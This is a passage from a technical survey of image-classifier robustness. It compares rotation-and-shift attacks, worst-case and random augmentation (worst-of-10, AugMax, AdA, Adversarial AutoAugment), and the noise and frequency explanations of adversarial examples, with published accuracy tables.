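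In the experiments of Engstrom and colleagues, the limits are rotations of 30 degrees and shifts of about 10%, which is 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels on their 299-pixel-wide ImageNet images. A pixel at position (u, v), measured from the centre, moves to

u′ = u·cos θ − v·sin θ + a

v′ = u·sin θ + v·cos θ + b

where θ is the angle and a and b are the two shifts. Black pixels fill the space that the image leaves empty. An attacker therefore has only three numbers to choose, and the study compares three ways of choosing them:

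- A gradient search runs PGD on the three numbers instead of on the pixel values. It starts at random and takes 200 steps, each 1% of a number's range.
- Worst-of-10 keeps the worst of ten random transformations.
- A grid search tries all 775 combinations of shifts and angles.

The table gives the accuracy of networks after standard training.

| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
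| None (clean accuracy) | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| One random transformation | 94.23% | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| Gradient search | 79.84% | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Worst-of-10 | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Grid search | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps lower accuracy no more than a single random draw does. For an ImageNet network trained with random rotations and shifts, accuracy is slightly higher after the gradient search (66.05%) than on clean images (65.96%).

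Random draws are better than gradients at finding rotations and shifts that cause errors, whereas for pixel changes, gradients find errors that random draws almost never hit. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the shift, they found many separate peaks, most of them low. The angles that cause errors on a given photograph are often scattered, with correctly classified angles in between. On MNIST there are fewer peaks but large flat regions, where the gradient gives no direction. A pixel attack can move in thousands of directions, so it can usually find one that still increases the loss. A rotation and shift can be adjusted only through the angle and two distances, so a gradient search that reaches a small peak gets stuck there.

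Accuracies measured on the grid are slightly too high, because the grid misses some errors. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) repeated part of its evaluation with 7,500 transformations per image instead of 775. The accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network trained on worst-of-10 choices fell from 70.35% to 68.28%, a much smaller gap than the differences between training methods.

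### Training on random and worst-of-10 choices

A full grid search at every training step would make training take hundreds of times as long, so Engstrom and colleagues used worst-of-10 as a faster substitute and compared it with random augmentation from the same set of transformations.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, one random | CIFAR-10, grid | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, one random | ImageNet, grid |
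|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.62% | 60.93% | 2.80% | 75.96% | 63.39% | 31.42% |
| Random | 90.02% | 90.92% | 58.90% | 65.96% | 68.60% | 32.90% |
| Worst-of-10 | 91.34% | 92.35% | 69.17% | 76.14% | 73.19% | 52.76% |

On CIFAR-10, random augmentation provides most of the improvement, 56 points, and choosing the worst of ten transformations adds another 10. On MNIST, random augmentation already raises grid accuracy from 26.02% to 95.79%, so worst-of-10 adds little, reaching 97.32%. On ImageNet, by contrast, there is almost no gain from random augmentation but a 21-point gain from worst-of-10.

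The ImageNet comparison puts the randomly augmented network at a disadvantage, though, because its clean accuracy is ten points below that of the other two, and any image a network misclassifies unaltered also counts as an error in the grid search. One way to correct for this is to count only the images that each network classifies correctly when they are unaltered. (The unaltered image is one of the 775 in the grid, so dividing grid accuracy by clean accuracy gives exactly this share.) Of those images, the standard network classifies 41% correctly under every transformation in the grid, the randomly augmented network 50%, and the worst-of-10 network 69%.

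Random augmentation thus helps more on ImageNet than it appears to from the raw figures, but worst-of-10 still helps much more. If the augmented network matched the worst-of-10 network's clean accuracy and still kept half of its correct images under the grid search, its grid accuracy would be about 38%. Its lower clean accuracy therefore explains roughly 5 of the 20 points between the two networks, and perhaps fewer, since the additional images it would classify correctly are probably harder than average.

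It is unclear why random augmentation lowered clean accuracy by ten points. Training on tilted images is probably not enough to explain the drop, because worst-of-10 training also uses them and lost no clean accuracy. The training schedule may have been unsuitable, which would make the comparison less fair to random augmentation than it looks.

Two further results from the same study make random augmentation look better on ImageNet. The "standard" network already trains on random crops, a milder augmentation that raises its grid accuracy by 15 points from 16.52%. In another experiment, Engstrom and colleagues put a black border around each image so that no part of the picture could leave the frame. Training on random rotations and shifts then raised grid accuracy from 15.38% to 28.51%, though clean accuracy again fell by nine points. They did not report worst-of-10 training in that setting.

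The robustness a network learns can also be specific to how the empty corners of a rotated image are filled. On CIFAR-10, the researchers tried filling them with a mirror image of the picture instead of black. A network trained on random transformations with black corners had a grid accuracy of 59.87% when the test images also had black corners, but 40.55% when they had mirrored ones. It had evidently learned to handle rotated pictures with black corners, and only partly rotation in general. Training with a random mixture of the two fillings gave 56.95% on black corners and 52.60% on mirrored ones.

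These networks are several years old, and newer ones may be less fragile. Echim and colleagues ran a simple affine attack on a vision transformer in 2025 and it did little harm, but the attack was weak.

### Voting at test time

A classifier can also use random transformations after training. Engstrom and colleagues had each network classify several copies of a picture, randomly rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5%, and return the most common label. This helps if the transformations that cause errors are isolated. If one copy in five gets the wrong label, the majority of nine random copies is wrong only about 2% of the time.

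| Training | CIFAR-10 grid, single → vote | ImageNet grid, single → vote |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.82% → 7.85% | 31.42% → 40.21% |
| Random | 58.90% → 69.65% | 32.90% → 44.46% |
| Worst-of-10 | 69.17% → 77.33% | 52.76% → 56.45% |

On CIFAR-10, random augmentation with voting matches worst-of-10 training without it. On ImageNet, voting raises the clean accuracy of the randomly augmented network from 65.96% to 72.44%, recovering most of what random augmentation lost. Voting suits networks trained on rotated images, but it lowers the standard CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy from 92.62% to 80.37%. The highest grid accuracy on CIFAR-10, 81.52%, comes from voting with a network trained on the worst of ten transformations from a slightly larger set, with rotations of up to 40 degrees. Voting needs no extra training, but every classification requires several passes through the network.

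### Penalizing changed predictions

Neither random augmentation nor worst-of-10 training tells the network that two versions of a picture should get the same answer. Yang and colleagues added this as a penalty:

L(θ, x, y) + λ · KL(p(t(x))‖p(x))

The formula is the same as in TRADES, but with rotations and shifts instead of small pixel changes, and p again stands for the network's class probabilities. The transformation t can be a single random draw or the worst of ten, so the experiment separates the effect of the penalty from the effect of the search.

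| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, grid | SVHN, clean | SVHN, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.11% | 9.52% | 95.48% | 18.85% |
| Random | 89.93% | 58.29% | 93.97% | 82.60% |
| Worst-of-10 | 91.76% | 71.17% | 96.03% | 90.35% |
| Random with penalty | 89.33% | 73.50% | 96.16% | 90.69% |
| Worst-of-10 with penalty | 90.41% | 77.47% | 96.13% | 92.71% |

(The last row applies the main loss to the transformed image. Applying it to the original instead changes CIFAR-10 grid accuracy by only 0.13 points.)

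With the penalty, a single random draw does better than the worst of ten draws without it. The search still helps when the penalty is used, but its contribution on CIFAR-10 shrinks from 13 points to 4. Better use of random transformations therefore provides much of the benefit that seemed to come from finding bad ones. The comparison slightly favours the penalty because the researchers chose λ using grid accuracy on the test images, although they report gains over a wide range of values. A penalized step processes both the original and the transformed image, so to make the comparison fairer, they also trained the other methods with twice the usual batch size and reported the better result.

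On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network trained with random draws and the penalty also beat G-ResNet44, a specialized network whose filters come in rotated and mirrored copies. G-ResNet44 reached a grid accuracy of 71.64% after training with random rotations, about two points less than the ordinary network.

A poor search can work surprisingly well in training. Yang and colleagues replaced the ten draws with five steps of gradient search, which is nearly useless as an attack on this set. Without a penalty, the resulting CIFAR-10 network had a grid accuracy of 69.74%, close to that of worst-of-10. With a penalty and a mixture of original and transformed images, it reached 78.93%, the best result for an ordinary network in the study. Training apparently needs only fairly difficult transformations, not the worst one. Evaluation still requires the worst one, because the gradient search alone would have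 put the first network's accuracy at 89.87% instead of 69.74%.

On SVHN, robustness did not reduce clean accuracy. Yang and colleagues prove that this should happen under certain conditions. Suppose that all possible images fall into separate groups, each containing the transformed versions of one picture, and that every image in a group has the same correct label. A classifier whose answers vary within a group could instead give its best answer for every image in that group without raising its average loss. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the most robust classifier is therefore also the most accurate on clean images.

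The argument doesn't carry over to small pixel changes, because the sets around neighbouring images overlap and can connect images with different labels. It is also idealized for rotations of up to 30 degrees, since an image rotated by 30 degrees has its own set, which extends to 60 degrees. The theorem is consistent with the difference between the two datasets. Photographed house numbers often appear at an angle, so training on tilted digits helps on the clean test set, whereas most CIFAR-10 objects are upright.

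### The cost of finding rare failures

Worst-of-10 training computes ten forward passes and one backward pass, while ordinary training computes one of each. Engstrom and colleagues report that it takes about six times as long overall. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how rare the failures are.

The network misclassifies some images for about 1% of the allowed transformations, like the one with 8 errors in 775. Random augmentation trains the network on one transformation of such an image per epoch (pass through the training set). Over 200 epochs, that includes about 2 failures on average, with a 13% chance of none. Worst-of-10 tries ten transformations per epoch and trains on the worst one. About 20 of its 2,000 draws are failures, and because two occasionally fall in the same set of ten, the network trains on a failure in about 19 epochs.

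The last column of the next table gives random augmentation the same computing time as worst-of-10, which allows 1,200 epochs instead of 200.

| Share of transformations that fail | Random, 200 epochs | Worst-of-10, 200 epochs | Random, 1,200 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 failures | 2 | 1.2 |
| 1% | 2 | 19 | 12 |
| 20% | 40 | 179 | 240 |

In the same time, worst-of-10 supplies about 60% more rare failures than random augmentation, but fewer common ones. Its larger advantage is that failures make up a greater share of its training steps. At a failure rate of 1%, nearly a tenth of its steps on this image use a failure, compared with a hundredth for random augmentation, so harmless transformations dilute the training signal from failures much less.

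The calculation assumes, not quite accurately, that the same transformations fail throughout training and that a failure always has a higher loss than a success. An untrained network fails on nearly everything, and each weight update can remove some failures and create others. Most images that still fail at the end of training will have gone through a period when failures were common and random augmentation worked well.

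Neither study trained with plain random augmentation for six times as many epochs, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy gain would remain if both methods used the same compute. Going beyond ten draws improves accuracy only slightly. Yang and colleagues found that using the worst of 20 raised CIFAR-10 grid accuracy by 0.2 to 0.9 points, depending on the penalty, but took about three times as long to train.

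If the transformations that cause errors stayed similar from one epoch to the next, a program could save work by remembering them. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (Barbany Mayor, 2020) tests this idea on MNIST with an evolution strategy, which keeps the worst transformation found so far and tries random variations on it. The program stores this transformation for each training image and resumes from it in the next epoch. It tries larger variations after finding a worse transformation and smaller ones after failing to find one.

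With ten tries per step, the method reached a grid accuracy of 86.24%, compared with 87.16% for ten fresh random draws. It needed 50 tries to reach 90.08%. Memory therefore gave no advantage at equal cost, which would make sense if the failures keep moving, though a weak search could have the same effect. (The "augmented" network in the same study says little about random augmentation, because it trained on mirrored digits, which are not among the transformations in the attack.)

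Barbany Mayor then added shear and separate horizontal and vertical scaling, which raised the number of adjustable parameters from three to six. Even with only five values for each new parameter, the grid would grow from 775 transformations to 96,875. Random draws also become less reliable. A network trained on the worst of ten had an accuracy of 75.91% when tested on the worst of ten transformations per image, and 39.58% when tested on the worst of 100. The evolution strategy came close to this in two of three runs and did much worse in the third.

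### AugMax

Larger sets of alterations force a choice about which parts to search and which to leave to chance. AugMax keeps AugMix's random operations and strengths and searches only for the mixing weights:

maximize L(θ, m·x + (1 − m)·(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃), y)

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the copies altered by AugMix's three chains, the weights w add up to 1, and m is the share of the original image. This leaves three free numbers, as many as for a rotation with shifts. Here gradients do work, presumably because the image changes smoothly as the weights change. The program takes up to ten gradient steps, or five on ImageNet, and stops early once it has a suitable image. The training loss is the average of the losses on the original and the mixture, plus AugMix's penalty for inconsistent predictions.

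Wang and colleagues also changed how the network rescales its internal signals. Their method, DuBIN, uses separate statistics for original and altered images, and rescales half of the signals for each image individually. On CIFAR-10-C, AugMax with DuBIN reached 90.36% to 92.11% accuracy on three networks, compared with 89.01% to 89.49% for AugMix on ordinary versions of the same networks.

Part of that gain comes from the new layers. The study repeated the comparison on one of the networks, a WRN-40-2, with both methods using the same layers.

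| Method and layers | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | CIFAR-100-C accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix, ordinary layers | 89.01% | 64.56% |
| AugMix, DuBIN | 89.74% | 65.02% |
| AugMax, DuBIN | 90.67% | 66.35% |

Searching for the weights adds 0.9 points on CIFAR-10-C, more than half of the improvement, and 1.3 points on CIFAR-100-C, about three-quarters of it. On ImageNet-C, the complete method lowered the mean corruption error by only 0.5 (from 83.08 to 82.56), and clean accuracy fell by 0.4 points. The search takes much less time than adversarial training on pixel changes. An epoch on ImageNet took 5,264 seconds with AugMax, 3,622 with AugMix, and 37,162 with adversarial training.

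AugMax also helps with transformations outside its own search. Under the worst of ten rotations and shifts, a CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 30.30% after ordinary training, 54.30% after AugMix and 63.20% after AugMax. AugMix's pool includes rotations and shifts, so some improvement was to be expected, but the search adds nearly nine points to it. (The AugMax network again had the new layers, which may account for some of this.)

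The most informative experiment in the study varies how much the search controls. All the networks are ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-100.

| Strengths of the operations | Mixing weights | Clean accuracy | CIFAR-100-C accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing (ordinary training) | – | 77.99% | 48.46% |
| Random | Random (AugMix) | 78.23% | 62.67% |
| Random | Searched (AugMax) | 78.52% | 64.02% |
| Searched | Random | 72.36% | 56.89% |
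| Searched | Searched | 56.61% | 38.65% |

Choosing every part of the augmentation by worst-case search gives a network that is worse than an ordinary one on both clean and corrupted images. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity, because a search for the highest loss keeps returning similar images, while random choice gives more varied ones. Another likely cause is that the strongest combinations damage the picture so much that its label no longer applies. A truck rotated by 30 degrees is still recognizable, so even the worst-case rotation within that limit is a fair training example. But the truck may not be recognizable after several operations in a row at the strengths that raise the loss most.

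### Searching the weights of an image-to-image network

DeepAugment distorts photographs by passing them through a neural network with randomly damaged weights. AdversarialAugment, or AdA, by Calian and colleagues, searches for the damage instead. Let c be a network that takes an image and returns one, with trained weights φ, and let δ be a change to those weights. The classifier's training then makes this quantity as small as possible:

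(1/N) Σᵢ (the largest L(θ, c(xᵢ; φ + δ), yᵢ) over all δ of size at most ν)

The size of δ is the largest ratio, across layers, of the length of a layer's change to the length of its original weights. The usual limit on CIFAR-10 is ν = 0.015, so no layer's weights may change by more than 1.5%. For each training image, the program starts from a random δ and takes ten PGD steps (three on ImageNet), computing gradients through the classifier and the image-to-image network. If the resulting image falls below a fixed threshold on a standard measure of structural similarity to the original, the program blends the two images until the result meets it.

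Calian and colleagues tried four image-to-image networks, trained for tasks such as compressing pictures or filling in missing pixels. The best on CIFAR-10 was EDSR, which sharpens low-resolution images and has about 1.4 million weights. Combined with AugMix and DeepAugment, it gave an error of 7.83% on CIFAR-10-C, a record in 2021. They quote errors of 8.11% for DeepAugment and 10.90% for AugMix. The search reduced the error only slightly, since their own network trained with AugMix and DeepAugment but without AdA had an error of 7.99%.

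The benefits are much clearer for small pixel changes, which the methods in the first six rows of the table below do not use in training. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ columns give robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, measured with AutoAttack and another attack that targets each wrong class.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C error | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ2, 1.0 | ℓ∞, 1/255 | ℓ∞, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29.37% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 17.37% | 0.47% |
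| AugMix | 12.26% | 0.13% | 0.00% | 42.26% | 7.17% |
| DeepAugment | 11.94% | 3.46% | 0.00% | 60.16% | 23.55% |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 7.99% | 2.87% | 0.00% | 62.78% | 23.21% |
| AdA | 15.47% | 9.28% | 0.09% | 72.41% | 41.13% |
| AdA, AugMix and DeepAugment | 7.83% | 18.63% | 0.99% | 77.72% | 49.95% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 23.64% | 51.66% | 16.64% | 82.32% | 78.20% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 17.42% | 67.06% | 30.73% | 85.98% | 79.77% |

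Adding AdA to the two random methods more than doubles robust accuracy at 2/255, while clean accuracy falls only from 95.42% to 94.92%. The effect fades quickly as the budget grows, and at 4/255 the network trained with all three methods has a robust accuracy of 13.88%. Adversarial training on pixel changes gives much higher robust accuracy at every budget.

Calian and colleagues tested the effect of the search by training with zero PGD steps, which left δ at its random starting point. The error on CIFAR-10-C was 28.35%, almost the same as with ordinary training. Ten steps reduced it to 15.47%. They conclude that adversarial training is necessary and random sampling is not enough.

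That holds for this set of weight changes, but the set has over a million dimensions. The effects of small random changes to so many weights mostly cancel, as with the pixel changes in the linear example. DeepAugment makes much larger random changes to the weights, and its error is only 11.94%. Random choice from a broad set can therefore beat a search through a narrow one. Adding AdA to DeepAugment alone raised the error slightly, to 12.37%.

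AdA made a larger difference on ImageNet, where there was more room for improvement. Using all four image-to-image networks with AugMix and DeepAugment lowered the mean corruption error from 70.05 to 62.90, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 71.57% to 69.26%. The classifiers were trained on images reduced to 128 by 128 pixels to save computation, so their scores are not comparable with those of the earlier ResNet-50s. Some of the gain may also come from the variety of four image-to-image networks, since DeepAugment uses only two.

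The paper's theory gives a more modest reason to prefer a search. It assumes that the alterations available in training include every corruption the classifier will meet, and that none of them changes the correct label. With unlimited data, both random and worst-case choice then produce a classifier that makes no errors on those corruptions. When training is imperfect, a low worst-case loss still guarantees a low average loss however often each corruption occurs, but a classifier with a low average loss over random draws may do badly on corruptions those draws rarely produce. The assumption that training covers every corruption may not hold, though. When the researchers tried to reproduce the CIFAR-10-C corruptions by adjusting the weights of two of their image-to-image networks, they succeeded fairly well with most but not with snow or changes in brightness.

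### Adversarial AutoAugment and its critics

Searching for difficult alterations might also improve clean accuracy, which is what most users of augmentation want. In *Adversarial AutoAugment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a second network, the controller, to choose augmentation policies that raise the classifier's loss. A policy is ten image-editing operations in five pairs, each operation set to one of ten strengths. With 16 operations to choose from, there are (16 × 10)¹⁰, or about 10²², policies.

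In each epoch the controller draws eight policies, and the classifier trains on eight copies of every image, one per policy. The operations have no usable gradient, so the controller learns by trial and error. After each epoch it becomes more likely to produce the policies that led to high losses. The method is much milder than adversarial training because the controller chooses policies for the whole training set rather than the worst alteration of each image.

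On CIFAR-10, the error of a WRN-28-10 fell to 1.90%, compared with 2.68% for AutoAugment and 3.08% for Cutout. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues separated the ingredients for a ResNet-50:

| Augmentation | Copies of each image | Error on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 23.69% |
| Standard | 8 | 22.70% |
| Random policies | 8 | 21.68% |
| Policies from the controller | 8 | 20.60% |

The extra copies (along with a smoother learning-rate schedule), the random policies and the controller contributed almost equally to the three-point gain. Training took 1,280 GPU-hours, eight times as many as with one copy, but AutoAugment's separate policy search had taken 15,000.

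Blaas, Suau and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges of Adversarial Image Augmentations*, doubted that the controller succeeded because its policies were difficult. If it did, an exact search for the most difficult policy should do better still. To test this, they took a somewhat smaller set of policies, computed each one's average loss over the entire training set at the end of every epoch, and used the policy with the highest loss in the next epoch. With one copy of each image, this lowered the clean accuracy of a WRN-28-10 by 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.8 on CIFAR-100, relative to Cutout. Random policies raised it by 0.5 and 1.3 points.

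The exact search made very different choices from the controller. It chose rotation, colour inversion and brightness changes more than half the time, and one of the two highest strengths 77% of the time. The controller used those strengths less than 30% of the time and spread its choices almost evenly over the operations. Blaas and colleagues conclude that the controller behaves largely like a random sampler, perhaps with a helpful drift from easier to harder policies.

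They then tried to create such a drift deliberately. Three schedules that mixed easy and hard policies, or moved from one to the other, beat Cutout but not random choice. A fourth returned to easy policies at the end of training, so that the network finished on images closer to real ones. With two copies of each image, this schedule gained 0.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on CIFAR-100, while random policies gained 0.8 and 1.8.

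These results are good evidence against always choosing the hardest policy, and they are consistent with the failure of the full search in the AugMax experiments. They are weaker evidence against the controller. Blaas and colleagues used at most two copies of each image and did not retrain Adversarial AutoAugment, so their results don't explain its 1.1-point advantage over random policies on ImageNet, where both methods used eight copies and the same schedule. They also measured only clean accuracy. A network trained on the hardest rotations may do worse on upright photographs but be more reliable on tilted ones. A grid search could have tested this.

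## Noise, nearby errors and common image corruptions

A classifier can stay correct under nearly all random noise and still fail under every attack. The ResNet-18 described earlier withstood about 98% of random changes but had a robust accuracy of zero. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argues that the few errors classifiers make on noisy images are enough to explain why attacks succeed. If so, training on random noise should help against attacks, and adversarial training should help against noise.

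### From an error rate to a distance

Suppose a linear classifier labels an image correctly, and the image lies at distance d from the boundary where the label changes. All the errors are on the far side of that boundary, in a region called a half-space. Now add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across it. That part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. If Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong is

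μ = Φ(−d/σ), so d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.23 away from the original image. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.54, away from the original, which is 24 times as far. In three dimensions, a typical noisy copy would be 0.17 away, and most noisy copies would be closer than the nearest error. As in the earlier linear example, the gap between random and searched changes is large because there are so many dimensions.

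The distance to the boundary grows only slowly as errors become rarer. With the same noise, the boundary is 0.31 away if one noisy copy in a thousand is misclassified, and 0.48 away if one in a million is. To keep errors outside the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 128/255 in the ℓ2 norm, a linear classifier must misclassify at most about three noisy copies in ten million.

Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula describes them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. On several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, the distance to that error was close to the linear prediction for most images. The adversarially trained network deviated the most, with errors farther away than the formula predicts.

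One of their examples shows a limit of this evidence. At a noise level of σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and a search aimed at that class found one at 0.189. But a search for any wrong label found "indri" (a kind of lemur) at 0.024. The formula would predict an error that close only if the network misclassified about 38% of the noisy copies, a high rate for such mild noise.

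Given that a network makes errors on noisy images, the argument makes adversarial examples less surprising. It does not explain why the network misclassifies noisy copies of images that people would still label correctly.

### What the isoperimetric inequality covers

Ford and colleagues also use a theorem that holds for any classifier, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Take all the noisy copies of one image, and suppose the classifier gets a share μ of them wrong, with μ below one half. Then

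median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error ≤ −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

The right-hand side is the same as in the linear formula because, among all sets that contain a share μ of the noisy copies, a half-space gains the fewest copies when every point within a distance ε is added to it. Enlarged in the same way, the set of errors therefore contains at least a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ) of the copies, which reaches one half when ε = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ). With an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies must be within 0.23 of an error.

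The theorem bounds distances from noisy images, not from clean ones. Almost all noisy copies are more than 5 away from the clean photograph, so a classifier could be right about everything within a distance of 1 from the photograph and still misclassify 1% of the copies. Only the claim about noisy images therefore follows from the theorem, and the claim about clean images depends on the measurements in the previous section.

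Ford and colleagues ran PGD on 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and found that, for all five of their networks, the distance from the noisy images to the nearest error was already close to the bound. That distance can't increase much unless the network makes fewer errors in noise, and training on noise alone does not achieve this. A network trained on CIFAR-10 with noise of σ = 0.15 had 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images.

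### Noise training and adversarial training on the same corruptions

Ford and colleagues then compared the two training methods on CIFAR-10-C. They trained a WRN-28-10 on images with Gaussian noise, drawing σ at random between 0 and 0.1 for each image. For adversarial training, they used the network by Mądry and colleagues, with a limit of 8/255. The noise and blur rows below are averages over three kinds of noise and five kinds of blur.

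| Test images | Ordinary | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All corruptions except Gaussian noise | 76.3% | 81.2% | 80.9% |
| Noise | 58.5% | 88.1% | 77.8% |
| Blur | 74.6% | 76.5% | 81.8% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 71.5% | 72.7% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 58.9% | 77.0% |
| Fog, highest severity | 76.6% | 38.0% | 44.2% |
| Contrast, highest severity | 85.7% | 19.4% | 55.3% |

Noise training and adversarial training have almost equal overall averages, but their results differ widely by type of corruption. Noise training did better on noise, and adversarial training did better on every kind of blur. Noise training's small gain over ordinary training on blur comes entirely from frosted glass, where accuracy rose from 51.1% to 79.6%; accuracy fell on the other four blurs. Both methods did much worse than ordinary training on fog and contrast. Training with stronger noise (σ up to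 0.4) lowered the overall average to 74.7%, below the ordinary network's.

Noise training makes a classifier somewhat more robust to searched perturbations, but adversarial training helps much more, even when the perturbations are tiny. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) measured the difference on ImageNet, using two gradient-based attacks and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step. A ResNet-50 had a robust accuracy of 18.1% after ordinary training, 28.1% after noise training and 58.5% after adversarial training.

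The benefit of noise training can also depend on image details that people can barely see. Ford and colleagues trained Inception v3, an ImageNet network, on noise with σ up to 0.4. Under the most severe Gaussian noise, it classified 57% of images correctly when the noise was added directly, but 10% on the published ImageNet-C files, which store the same kind of noisy image as compressed JPEGs. Across the corruptions the researchers could test, noise training raised average accuracy by 7.6 points without compression and by 3.9 points with it.

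### Noise as a test of defences

If resistance to attack and resistance to noise increase together, a defence that works should also reduce errors on noisy images. Ford and colleagues applied this test to published ImageNet defences that others, including Athalye and colleagues, had already broken. The defences included reducing the number of brightness levels, JPEG compression, removing noise with a neural network, and random resizing. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. The test only requires adding noise and counting errors, so a researcher could have run it before publication without designing an attack.

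The test can fail in the other direction, as the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues shows. It resists ℓ∞ changes well but handles most kinds of noise worse than an ordinary network. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. With pepper noise (random black pixels), its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4%.

The network seems to have learned to round each pixel to black or white, which suits MNIST because nearly all its pixels are close to one or the other. Rounding at 0.5 removes any change of up to 0.3 from such a pixel. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, however, pushes about 5% of pixels past 0.5, or about 37 of the 784 pixels in a digit, and rounding then flips each of these from black to white or the reverse. Rounding is far from linear, so the half-space argument does not apply. A defence that fails the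 noise test may therefore still be robust within its own perturbation set, although the failure is a good reason to attack it more carefully.

### The frequency account

The losses on fog and contrast need another explanation. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) looked for one in the spatial frequencies of images. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are slow changes in brightness across the image, and high frequencies are fine detail such as edges and texture. Most of the energy in photographs is at low frequencies. Gaussian noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so a larger share of its energy is in fine detail. Blur mainly removes fine detail, whereas fog and reduced contrast mainly change the low frequencies.

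Yin and colleagues propose that noise training and adversarial training both make a network rely less on high frequencies and more on low ones, so it becomes more robust to damage to fine detail but less robust to damage to gradual changes in brightness. To test this, they added one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 images, each with an ℓ2 length of 4, and recorded the error rate for each frequency. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The noise-trained and adversarially trained networks were much more robust at high frequencies but slightly less robust at the lowest. When they added random noise of length 8, restricted to a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the other two.

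They also built the proposed preference directly into networks by filtering out high or low frequencies before classification. The table shows CIFAR-10-C accuracy and includes AutoAugment for comparison.

| Training | Clean | All corruptions | Shot noise | Defocus blur | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% | 77.3% | 67.7% | 84.6% | 90.0% | 82.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.7% | 82.9% | 92.3% | 83.7% | 71.9% | 57.0% |
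| Adversarial | 87.3% | 81.0% | 82.8% | 83.6% | 72.6% | 77.0% |
| High frequencies removed | 92.4% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 90.6% | 81.9% | 69.2% |
| Low frequencies removed | 93.8% | 67.5% | 53.7% | 74.9% | 88.1% | 78.1% |
| AutoAugment | 96.9% | 86.1% | 78.3% | 92.3% | 94.6% | 95.3% |

Two results are good evidence that frequency matters. Removing high frequencies produced the same pattern of gains and losses, even without noise or search in training. On ImageNet, removing low frequencies had the opposite effect, raising accuracy from 57.2% to 64.6% on fog and from 44.5% to 49.1% on contrast.

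The contrast figures vary between comparisons, though. The ordinary network here scores ten points lower on contrast than the one in the comparison by Ford and colleagues. Adversarial training therefore lowers the contrast score by only about 5 points instead of 15, a smaller drop than on clean images.

The frequency explanation also fails one direct test. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random "fog noise" whose strength at each frequency matched that of the fog corruption. This should have helped with fog if frequency were all that mattered, but accuracy fell from 96.1% to 90.9% on the mildest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% on the most severe. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies fairly easily, because photographs contain little energy there, but cannot ignore the low frequencies that make up most of the picture. *Improving robustness against common corruptions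 with frequency biased models* (2021) adds that random changes to low frequencies destroy the normal statistics of a photograph, which real fog does not do in the same way.

Adversarial perturbations are not limited to high frequencies, so a filter that removes fine detail would not reliably remove them. PGD produced perturbations spread over all frequencies against the ordinary network and mostly low-frequency ones against the adversarially trained network. The ordinary network makes errors at nearly every frequency, so a search that cannot use high frequencies can use lower ones. This helps explain why JPEG compression failed as a defence.

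Training on more varied images avoided most of the trade-off. AutoAugment improved on ordinary training for every corruption except pixelation, even though Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast operations. Some of the remaining operations may still resemble the test corruptions, a problem Mintun and colleagues warned about in such comparisons. In another experiment, Yin and colleagues trained on all the corruptions except one and tested on the one left out. Accuracy was 90.2% on contrast and 90.6% on fog, both higher than with ordinary training, though one only slightly. Training on damaged images therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy on these corruptions.

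### Smaller perturbation limits

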